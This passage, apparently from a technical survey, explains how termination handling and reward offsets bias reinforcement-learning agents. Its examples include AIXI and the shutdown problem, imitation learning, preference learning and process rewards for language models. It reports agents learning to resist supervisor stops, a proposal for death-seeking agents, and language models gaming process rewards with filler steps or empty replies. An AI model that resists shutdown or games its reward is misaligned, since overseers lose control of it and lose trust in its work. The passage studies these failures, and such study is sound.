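The standard agent solves neither version of the task. In squares that aren't next to a goal, one move in three appears to end the episode for no reason, so the agent's estimates shrink quickly with distance. It estimates a value of 49 for the square next to the larger goal, about 31 for the square two steps away, about 20 at three steps and about 12 at four, although no episode is long enough to reach the goal from four steps away. The agent that bootstraps at the limit estimates about 49, 48, 46 and 45 for the same squares, so it is worth walking away from the smaller goal to reach the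 larger one.

A time limit also changes how much risk is sensible. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8, but causes a collision with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, waiting always gets the car to the exit, while overtaking all the way succeeds only about 35% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%. A collision is then no worse than running out of time, since both give zero reward. A time-aware agent learned to adjust its choices to the time left, while agents that could not observe the time left settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

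The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When Pardo and colleagues gave it a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, since it would never have to land. This is the best policy if the task really ends after 300 steps, but a bad one for a robot that has to keep going. Agents that bootstrapped at the limit trained on episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours.

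### How software separates the two signals

OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), defines termination as an end that depends on the state reached, such as success or failure, and truncation as an end that depends on time.

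They give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent may cross the line at a speed that would make the car crash a moment later. If the finish is a truncation, the agent drives as if the race continued, which is slower but safer. Termination is the right label if only the result counts, but truncation is better if the car has to be driven afterwards.

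Current software follows the same distinction. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice to switch off bootstrapping at true terminal states and keep it at time limits. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for graphics processors, uses a value of zero after termination and a separately supplied value after truncation. The second value must be supplied separately because the next state in the program's memory already belongs to a new episode, so its value would be wrong for the episode that was cut off.

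### Stops that do not end the task

Crashes and human interventions are harder to label than time limits, which are caused by a clock. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track without human help. When it hit a wall, a separate controller backed it away within a few seconds and the driving resumed. Programmers usually label such collisions as terminations. Honda and colleagues show that this adds a "hidden collision penalty" equal to the discounted value of all the driving after the recovery.

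Suppose the car can expect a return of 50 from normal driving, γ is 0.99 and recovery from a collision takes 40 steps. The delay reduces the return to about 33.5, a loss of about 16.5. Treating the collision as termination removes the full 50, so the hidden penalty is the difference between the two losses, about 33.5. If recovery takes only 20 steps, the actual loss falls to about 9 and the hidden penalty rises to about 41, so treating a collision as termination overstates the loss more when the car recovers faster.

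This penalty grows as the car drives better, and nobody chose its size, though a designer might welcome some extra caution around walls. It also matters most near the walls, where the fastest racing line runs. Honda and colleagues instead discount the value after recovery by the time that recovery took. Their car learned to drive substantially faster than cars trained with conventional methods, in simulation and on a real track.

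The method also applies an offset by subtracting the average reward from the reward at every step, including the recovery steps, where the ordinary reward is zero. Every value then shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same, as it does when the agent keeps receiving the offset in an absorbing state.

Human interventions raise the same problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that start from an imperfect policy and learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. In one test, on a simulated lunar lander, they gave the agent no reward or penalty for being stopped, so it should have kept its original policy. But when they labelled each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid being stopped and landed successfully far less often.

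They explain that if a stop counts as the end of the episode, the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected. This loss outweighed everything else in the objective, including the pull towards the original policy. They switched to labelling stops as truncations, so that the learning target includes the estimated value of continuing. The agent then loses only the penalty that the designer sets for a stop, which was 1 in their main experiments.

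### The end signal in Atari games

The end of an episode can also reveal what the designer wants. To see how far agents would get on curiosity alone, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained them in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the score. An agent's only reward was its own error in predicting what would happen next, so larger errors brought more reward.

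An ordinary end signal would have spoiled the test. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some of the games. In Breakout, the player stays alive by hitting a ball back towards a wall of bricks, which also breaks the bricks. If the rewards are negative instead, the agent tries to end the game as quickly as possible.

Their prediction error was squared, so it was never negative. If they had set the terminal value to zero, this reward would have worked partly as a survival bonus, and the agent might have scored well by avoiding death rather than through curiosity. They therefore removed the end signal and bootstrapped value estimates through every death, which made death an ordinary transition back to the start of the game.

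The agents still learned to avoid dying, apparently because dying returned them to the start, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well and earned little curiosity reward there. The better of the two main versions collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. This is stronger evidence for curiosity than it would have been with the end-of-episode signal left in, because survival had no built-in advantage. It also shows that an agent can avoid death for reasons unrelated to the terminal value.

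### Death in universal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence on zero in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates the weights as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

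Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, if it assigns 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the probability of death, since an agent that receives no further observation can take no further action.

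"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that when the probabilities of AIXI's next percept sum to less than one, treating the missing probability as the chance of death is equivalent to adding an absorbing death state with a reward of zero. Expected value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so missing probability contributes nothing. Assigning it to a state where the reward is always zero also contributes nothing, so every policy keeps its value. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a value of zero, although its design doesn't specify one.

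Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment, for which certain death is worth exactly 0. First, if rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, that value is positive, so the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. Second, if all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

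These theorems apply only when death is certain. When death is only possible, the size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, for example, the agent switches from a safe reward of 1 to a gamble for 2 that could kill it at an offset of −0.5, while both rewards are still positive.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was none. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one with a 10% chance of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 11%. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to zero, even if the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action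 it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be read as death, since they know of no strong argument that the two coincide. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of a world that carries on. On their alternative reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next, and the agent values it by assuming the worst possible continuation. They calculate this with the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected value among all the ways of filling in the missing probability.

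If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero forever, and the two readings give the same values. Otherwise, they differ. In the perilous environment, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent assumes that it will keep receiving at least 1 per step after its predictions end. Always taking the perilous action is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3. The safe action is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the perilous one.

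Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −5/3 and −2 but doesn't change the agent's preference, whereas the same offset reversed it under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the preference doesn't depend on where zero is, because the assumed continuation shifts with the rewards. The agent also doesn't pursue death, because an action that is certain to leave it without predictions gets the lowest possible value, whatever the sign of the rewards.

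But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead. Their result shows that the theorems about death depend on how the missing probability is interpreted as well as on the rewards.

### Resisting or seeking shutdown

Martin and colleagues connect their theorems to the shutdown problem, the concern that an intelligent agent might resist being switched off because it could no longer pursue its goal. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

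The proposal has a more basic weakness. A negative-reward agent does best by stopping as soon as it can, so it does useful work only while it can't stop. It also has no reason to choose a way of stopping that is safe for others. If people can switch it off and it can't do so itself, its best plan might be to alarm them so that they do.

A reward offset also cannot make an agent indifferent to shutdown in general. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and the agent expects a future return of 8 in one state and −3 in another. It resists shutdown in the first state and seeks it in the second. A constant reward per step acts as a single penalty or bonus for ending, which can balance one of these values but not both. To be indifferent, the agent would need a terminal value in each state equal to the return it could have expected from continuing.

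Labelling a stop as a truncation, as Pronovost and colleagues did in their experiments, does roughly this during training because the learning target includes the estimated value of continuing. An agent trained this way has no built-in incentive to prevent the stop, but it also has no incentive to keep the stop button working. Its indifference to being stopped depends on how accurate its value estimates are.

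The theorems apply to idealised agents. AIXI cannot be computed, and the version that seeks or avoids certain death knows its environment perfectly from the start. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. The comparison between continuing and ending still applies to ordinary trained agents, as Kobayashi's pendulum and robot show, but only for endings that the agent meets in training or can predict. If nobody switches an agent off during training, the terminal value in its software does not determine how it will respond to being switched off later.

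## Learned rewards whose zero point is arbitrary

A designer who writes a reward function by hand can look up its constant. But many agents train on a reward that another program has learned from data, because nobody could write a formula for driving well or for a good proof. Such data usually show which steps are better than others, but they often don't determine how much a step is worth compared with no step at all, which is the comparison that matters when an agent can end the episode. When the data don't set the zero point, the choice of a formula, the starting weights of a neural network or something else does.

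### A bonus hidden in a logarithm

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert, without any reward from the task. A second program, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher D, so it learns to act in ways the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's.

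Two common formulas turn D into a reward that rises with D: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator does no better than chance, so D is 0.5 on every step and the formulas give 0.69 and −0.69 per step. The designer only meant to reward resemblance to the expert, but the first formula in effect includes a survival bonus and the second a living penalty.

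Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent can do with the hidden bonus alone. They fixed D at 0.5, so the first formula gave the same reward for every step. They then trained an agent on Hopper, the one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned much from its expert.

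The same bonus does harm when the task is to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again and only then to the goal. Let a be the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂, and g the reward for the step into the goal. The expert never steps back, so a fully trained discriminator gives that step D = 0 and a reward of −log 1 = 0. The two returns are

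expert: a + γg

loop: a + γ²a + γ³g.

The expert's route is better only if γg is more than γ²a + γ³g, which simplifies to

a < g(1 − γ²)/γ.

At γ = 0.99, a must be less than 0.0201g, or about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. The actual ratio of a to g is much higher. The move from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so its D is 0.5. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

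Kostrikov and colleagues give the resulting rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.10. The ratio is 0.63 either way, because changing the base multiplies every logarithm by the same factor. With this ratio, the expert's route would have the higher return only if γ were below about 0.73, and designers rarely discount that steeply.

### Learning what the ending is worth

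The looping agent gains reward because its objective counts everything after the goal as zero. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train the discriminator on endings too. They add an absorbing state after each real ending, in both the expert's recordings and the agent's, and mark it with an extra input. The discriminator compares how often the expert and the agent are in that state, and the agent gets the resulting reward for every step it spends there. An expert who finishes quickly spends much more time in the absorbing state than an agent that loops, so D is high there, which encourages the agent to finish. If the expert's episodes rarely end, as when it walks without falling, D is low there and the agent learns to avoid ending.

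They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. The agent failed completely when it was trained with the reward −log(1 − D) and received no reward after the episode ended, even with 600 demonstrations. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators once the absorbing state had a learned reward.

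Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out a weakness in the repair. If an episode can end in several ways, all of them lead to the same absorbing state, so an agent can match the expert's time there by ending the episode badly. They recommend a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative below it. In the three-state example, this reward is 0 for the move from s₁ to s₂, 0.69 for the step into the goal and minus infinity for stepping back, so the agent no longer gains by looping.

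They compared the formulas on five small grid tasks. In the first two, only success ends the episode. In the other three, opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or touching lava also ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
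| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5 on every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive reward almost never led to success, because the agents stayed in the room until time ran out. The plain living penalty in the third row uses no information from the expert, but it was enough to solve the empty room. With the learned absorbing reward, the agent opened the correct one of four doors about as often as it would have by picking at random. However, Jena and colleagues had adapted this method to a different kind of learning algorithm, which may partly explain the low scores. The neutral reward led log D by two to seven episodes out of 60 in the last three tasks.

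Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the neutral formula also needed the absorbing-state repair. Early in training, the discriminator can easily identify the agent's clumsy steps, so most of the rewards are negative. For example, a step with D = 0.2 gives a reward of −1.39. Agents therefore commonly learn to end the episode early, as an untrained walker does when penalties outweigh its other rewards.

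Task length probably explains much of the disagreement. Jena and colleagues' demonstrations last about ten steps, so an agent avoids few negative rewards by quitting, whereas a walker can avoid hundreds by falling. The neutral reward's zero point is sensible for an agent that already resembles the expert, but the reward still acts as a living penalty for a beginner.

### What comparisons leave open

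Another way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. Most methods then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned rewards over each clip. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

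Suppose the rewards in two 25-step clips sum to 8 and 6. The model predicts that people prefer the first clip 88% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the sums to 33 and 31, but the prediction is still 88%. The constant cancels in every pair of clips of equal length, so no number of these comparisons can determine it. Its final value depends on incidental details such as the network's starting weights.

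Knox and colleagues illustrate this problem with a grid world in which shifting the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the best policy avoid the goal. Both reward functions fit every set of such comparisons equally well. In their own experiments on grid worlds with terminal states, the standard model performed catastrophically without a special correction, whether the preferences came from people or from a program. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often fix the episode length when learning rewards from preferences.

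A bonus of b per step is equivalent to a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for ending the episode. If each clip is only one step long, the comparisons determine neither b nor the discount factor γ, so they don't determine the size of this penalty.

### Two ways to fix the constant

Knox and colleagues' first remedy is to assume instead that people choose between the two clips by comparing their regret, which is the expected return that the actions in each clip gave up compared with the best actions available. When every move has a predictable result, a clip's regret is the best return possible from its first state, minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the best return possible from its last state.

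Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows an agent taking two steps towards the goal without reaching it, and the other shows an agent taking two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent took two steps and ended two steps further from the goal than it began. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

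If each step instead earned 1, with discounting, every move that kept the episode going would be equally good. Both clips would then have zero regret, and the regret model would predict that people choose each clip half the time. A consistent preference for the first clip therefore rules out this reward function under the regret model, but not under the standard model. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the regret model recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. In a delivery game, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the standard model and led to better policies.

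The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. It also takes a lot of computation, because calculating regret requires the best possible return under a reward function that is still changing during training.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a remedy that keeps the standard model. When an episode ends partway through a clip, the rest of the clip is filled with steps in the absorbing state, each with a reward of zero. Suppose the episode ends after the first step of one three-step clip but continues throughout another. Adding a constant c to every reward outside the absorbing state raises the first clip's sum by c and the second's by 3c, so c no longer cancels when the two are compared.

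They tried this on 30 random grid worlds, using preferences that a program generated from regret. When people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward, the learned function approximates each action's advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action in the same state. The best action should therefore score 0 in every state. Adding the absorbing steps moved the best scores closer to 0 for every amount of data tested, but they did not reach 0.

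The effect on the agent's performance is less clear. The paper's text describes a large effect when the learned function serves as a reward, but a figure caption attributes the improvement to agents that pick the highest-scoring action. Only the text's account fits the theory, because adding a constant to every score can't change which action scores highest.

Even a small remaining error can matter, because an agent can collect it repeatedly. An agent that doesn't discount does best by never ending the episode if some loop through the grid has a positive total reward, and by ending it if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 comparisons between using the learned function as a reward and picking the action it scores highest. The two methods performed differently in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Knox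 and colleagues could not explain what determines that sign, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against termination often remains even with the absorbing steps.

The problem mostly disappears when developers train chatbots on human preferences in the usual way, because people compare whole responses and each response gets a single reward at its end. An offset then adds the same constant to every response's return, so it can't change which response is best. If developers summed the same learned reward over a conversation of many turns, the offset would matter again, and a positive one would favour keeping the conversation going.

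### Paying a language model for each step of reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem step by step can also get a reward for each step. A second network, called a process reward model, scores each step, typically by estimating the probability that the reasoning so far is correct. These scores lie between 0 and 1, so if training adds them up, the language model can increase its total reward by writing more steps. Adding up the logarithms of the scores would instead favor fewer steps, because a step with a score of 0.95 would add about −0.05 to the total instead of 0.95.

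In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added process rewards, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and got worse after that. The model had learned to write many short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji.

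In one example, the model's first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored about 0.12 each, and finished with a return of 146. In the main experiments a correct answer was worth 5, so about 42 nonsense steps at 0.12 each would add up to the same reward.

The way Gao and colleagues trained the scoring model helps explain why padding increased the reward. They labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Repeating a correct step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so the repeated step can also score highly.

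A suitable fixed penalty per step is hard to find. A penalty of 0.2 would make "Step nothing" a loss, but repeating a correct step worth 0.95 would still earn 0.75. A penalty above 0.95 would stop the repetition but make nearly every useful step a loss too. When Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty on artificially padded solutions, some still scored higher than the correct originals. Standardising the scores to average zero only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and fell to 12.4% after five. Even with standardised scores, a model can still gain from steps that score above the average.

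They had more success with two other changes:

- Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.95 earns nothing and "Step nothing" costs 0.78. Padding can no longer raise the return.
- Delta pays the difference between a step's score and the next one's, a relative of potential-based shaping. The second-to-last step gets its own score and the last step gets nothing. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 before the last step become rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to the first score, 0.9. The total stays at 0.9 however many steps follow the first.

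Delta also makes an offset harmless for any solution of at least two steps, because adding a constant to every score raises the total by that constant only once, regardless of the number of steps.

With both changes, accuracy was 31.4%, less than one percentage point above training on correct answers alone. On this model, the changes mostly undid the harm from the process rewards. On larger and more specialised models, the combination also did slightly better than training on correct answers alone in nearly every comparison.

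### When the model writes too few steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found bias in both directions. When they summed process rewards, training collapsed within 25 updates, partly because the model learned to write planning steps, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem.

Another failure came from the baseline, a number that training subtracts from the return to steady its updates. An ordinary baseline doesn't depend on what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues tried one that subtracted, at every step, the average reward per step of other answers to the same question, so the total subtracted depended on how many steps the model wrote. Suppose two answers each earn 0.6 in total and the average is 0.1 per step. A three-step answer is left with 0.3 and a six-step answer with 0. The model ended up writing its whole answer as a single step. A negative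 average would have favoured extra steps instead.

They solved this by spreading the baseline over tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time, and dividing by the maximum length instead of each answer's own length. To stop the model from raising its total reward by adding high-scoring steps, they also replaced the sum of the rewards with an approximation of the lowest one. An extra step can then lower an answer's value but never raise it, and adding a constant to every score shifts that value by the constant, however many steps the answer has.

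On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on process rewards averaged 49.3%, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% when rewarded only for correct answers. But after 270 updates, it too began to exploit the scores, replying with text such as "Thank you" or with nothing. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%.

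The process reward isn't always the reason a model writes fewer steps, though. *ExpRL* (2026) found that its model wrote fewer marked steps after training, and traced this mainly to a separate penalty on long answers. Without the penalty, the number of steps stayed much more varied, although that run seems to have used a different base model variant.

### Conditions against length gaming in 2026

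Some designs from 2026 state explicit conditions under which extra length can't increase the reward. *ProRL* (2026), which studies a system that recommends a sequence of items, analyses a simple policy that stops with the same probability after each item. If the average reward is positive at every position, standard training pushes the probability of stopping towards zero, and the sequence grows to its maximum length however poor the items are. The paper proposes making the rewards at each step average zero. Gao and colleagues' experience with standardised scores suggests that this may not be enough for a language model, which can search for steps that score above the average.

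*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer. Training normally gives every token of a wrong answer the same negative weight, which makes all of them less likely. *Cliff* treats the tokens before the mistake more leniently, giving each a weight of λA − b. A is the weight for tokens in correct answers before b is subtracted, λ is a setting the designer chooses, and b is a constant that makes the weights average zero across a group of answers.

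They then state two conditions that together rule out gaming by length:

- A correct answer must always get a higher total weight than a wrong one. In their setting, a λ below about 0.3 guarantees this.
- A wrong answer must not be able to raise its total by stretching the part before the mistake. This requires λA − b to be zero or less, so that each extra token earns nothing or costs something.

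In their experiments b was only about 0.05, so the second condition requires a λ close to zero, and they chose zero. With that setting, answers averaged 1,506 tokens and accuracy was 65.7%. With λ = 1, answers averaged 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0%. But with λ = 0.5, which is above their limit for the first condition, answers averaged only 1,481 tokens. Meeting the conditions rules out gaming in theory, but a model trained with a λ that violates them doesn't necessarily learn to game. Han and colleagues also note that a longer correct part is welcome if it contains real reasoning.

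Han and colleagues also count any answer that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. Such an answer may contain no mistake because it was cut off before making one, so without this rule a model could earn credit by never finishing.

Other designs limit the total that steps can earn. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its highest earlier level, so repetition earns nothing. *ProcessThinker* (2026) averages the step scores instead of adding them, and gives a separate format reward only if the number of steps is within a set range. With averaging, a constant added to every score doesn't favor longer or shorter solutions, but a model can still raise its average by padding a weak solution with easy, high-scoring steps.

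The same problem arises when language models operate software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that agents rewarded for each action on a web page keep filling in fields and never submit the form.

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to complete tasks with several subgoals by using software tools to inspect images. They reward the agent for changes in its verified progress, so completing a subgoal at step 5 of 20 earns credit once, and losing a subgoal then regaining it earns nothing overall. A reward equal to the total progress at each step would credit the subgoal completed at step 5 16 times. On 500 test episodes, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for agents rewarded for changes than for agents rewarded for total progress.

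### Where the missing zero can come from

In imitation, preference learning and process rewards, the data help to rank one step against another, and the agent's choices determine how many steps there are. For imitation and process rewards, the designer can know the direction of the bias in advance, because the signs of −log(1 − D), log D and a summed probability are clear before training starts. But a reward function learned from comparisons could favour either continuing the episode or ending it, and two training runs on the same data could differ in which they favour.

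They also differ in where the missing information can come from. An expert's recordings show when and how episodes end, so a method can learn the value of an ending from data it already has. Comparisons of equally long clips contain this information only if some clips include endings or if people consider more than the rewards they see in the clips. For mathematics problems, the correct answer provides a check from outside the process reward, but a language model can still add steps easily and even decide what counts as a step. Limiting the total reward from all steps is therefore a stronger remedy there than shifting the zero point.

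Kostrikov and colleagues' test with a fixed discriminator would also be useful outside imitation learning. A designer can replace a learned reward with its average value, train an agent on that constant alone and see whether it stalls, adds needless steps or ends the episode early. Any such behaviour must come from the constant, because the reward contains nothing else.

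## Measuring the risk tolerance that a reward function implies

Before training anything, a designer can calculate how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile. Knox and colleagues' indifference equation uses only the returns, G, of three outcomes: a safe one (B), a risky attempt that succeeds (C) and a risky attempt that fails (A). Solving G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A) for p, the break-even chance of success, gives the implied risk tolerance, 1 − p. In a video game, B might be finishing the level at once, C finishing it with extra points, and A running out of time while collecting them.

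Suppose a successful drive returns 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 90%, so the agent accepts a crash risk of up to 10%. The table shows how this limit changes when the designer adds a constant to the reward at every step, assuming that a successful drive takes 100 steps and a crash happens after 50.

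| Constant per step | Steps paid while parked | Success | Crash | Parked | Accepted crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | −90 | 0 | 10% |
| +0.1 | 0 | 20 | −85 | 0 | 19% |
| −0.05 | 0 | 5 | −92.5 | 0 | 5% |
| −0.05 | 500 | 5 | −92.5 | −25 | 31% |

If the agent receives the 0.1 reward on each of 100 steps in all three cases, the returns become 20, −80 and 10, and the accepted risk goes back to 10%.

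The last two rows contain the same living penalty. It makes the car more cautious if parking ends the episode at once, and more reckless if the parked car keeps incurring the penalty until a time limit. Which way a constant moves the risk tolerance therefore depends on how long the safe option lasts compared with the alternatives, and a designer can't infer it from the constant's sign alone.

The designer can also choose a tolerance and solve the equation for the crash return. Without a constant, a tolerance of 1% requires a crash return of 10 − 10/0.01 = −990.

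### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied the method to research on autonomous driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to ask for the details missing from the other nine. Collisions appeared to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test.

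For each one they estimated the return of a successful drive, of a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, and of a car that never leaves its parking place. They did not discount, assumed that good driving incurs no avoidable penalties, and usually took a trip to be 1 km long if they couldn't establish its length. They then converted p into a distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

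At p = 90%, the car completes nine trips for every crash and drives half of the trip on which it crashes. If each trip is 1 km, it drives 9.5 km per collision.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of the seven came from a car-racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows two of the seven and the two that ranked staying parked above crashing.

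| Task | Success | Crash | Parked | Accepted crash risk | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | Any | – |
| Roundabout in CARLA (2019) | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | Any | – |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd (2019) | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% | 1.02 |

The appendix lists a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but the formula beside it gives about −2,342, the value that fits the reported risk tolerance.

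In the roundabout task, the car loses 11 points for a crash, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane. At the best speed it earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it can offset that loss with less than a quarter of a second of driving.

Much of the risk tolerance implied by the two rewards that passed this test comes from a living penalty. The intersection reward gives −0.01 per step, and a car that waits out the 20-second limit receives it 100 times. Without this penalty, the accepted crash risk would fall from 16.5% to 9.1%. With the penalty and everything else unchanged, extending the limit to the 60 seconds that the same study used for intersections with blocked views would raise the accepted risk to about 35%, though the time limit was probably chosen without crash risk in mind.

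LeTS-Drive gives no reward for arriving, so its penalty of 0.1 per step is the only reason to drive. Without that penalty, staying parked would have a return of 0 and a perfect drive a return of −1.8. The return for staying parked also depends on the 120-second limit, which was only a training limit. Knox and colleagues treated it as the end of the episode to get a finite return. If the task instead continued indefinitely, a parked car's penalties would grow without bound, and even a certain crash would be better than waiting forever.

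All nine rewards permit a higher crash rate than the paper's estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. That estimate is the crash rate of drivers that age multiplied by 37, the increase in risk that an earlier study attributed to drink. LeTS-Drive's reward came closest, but it still permits a crash rate 2,000 times as high as the estimate. The comparison is rough, since the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police and the simulated trips are short and full of hazards, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

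The tolerance matters when driving carries unavoidable risk, as in heavy fog, and the car has to choose between driving and staying put. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. A successful drive returns more than a crash under all nine rewards, so a car that can avoid crashing has good reason to.

Adding 5 per step could repair the roundabout reward if the car kept its original speed. A parked car would collect the offset for all 500 steps of the time limit, so the returns would be 2,475 for success, 1,226.5 for a crash and 2,450 for parking, and the accepted crash risk would be 2%. But the offset also rewards slower driving. If the car halves its speed and arrives just as time runs out, it gets 3,700 for success and 1,839 for a crash halfway, and the accepted risk rises to 67%. The method takes the three trajectories as given, so after changing a constant the designer has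 to check which trajectories the agent would now choose.

### Why designers keep crash penalties low

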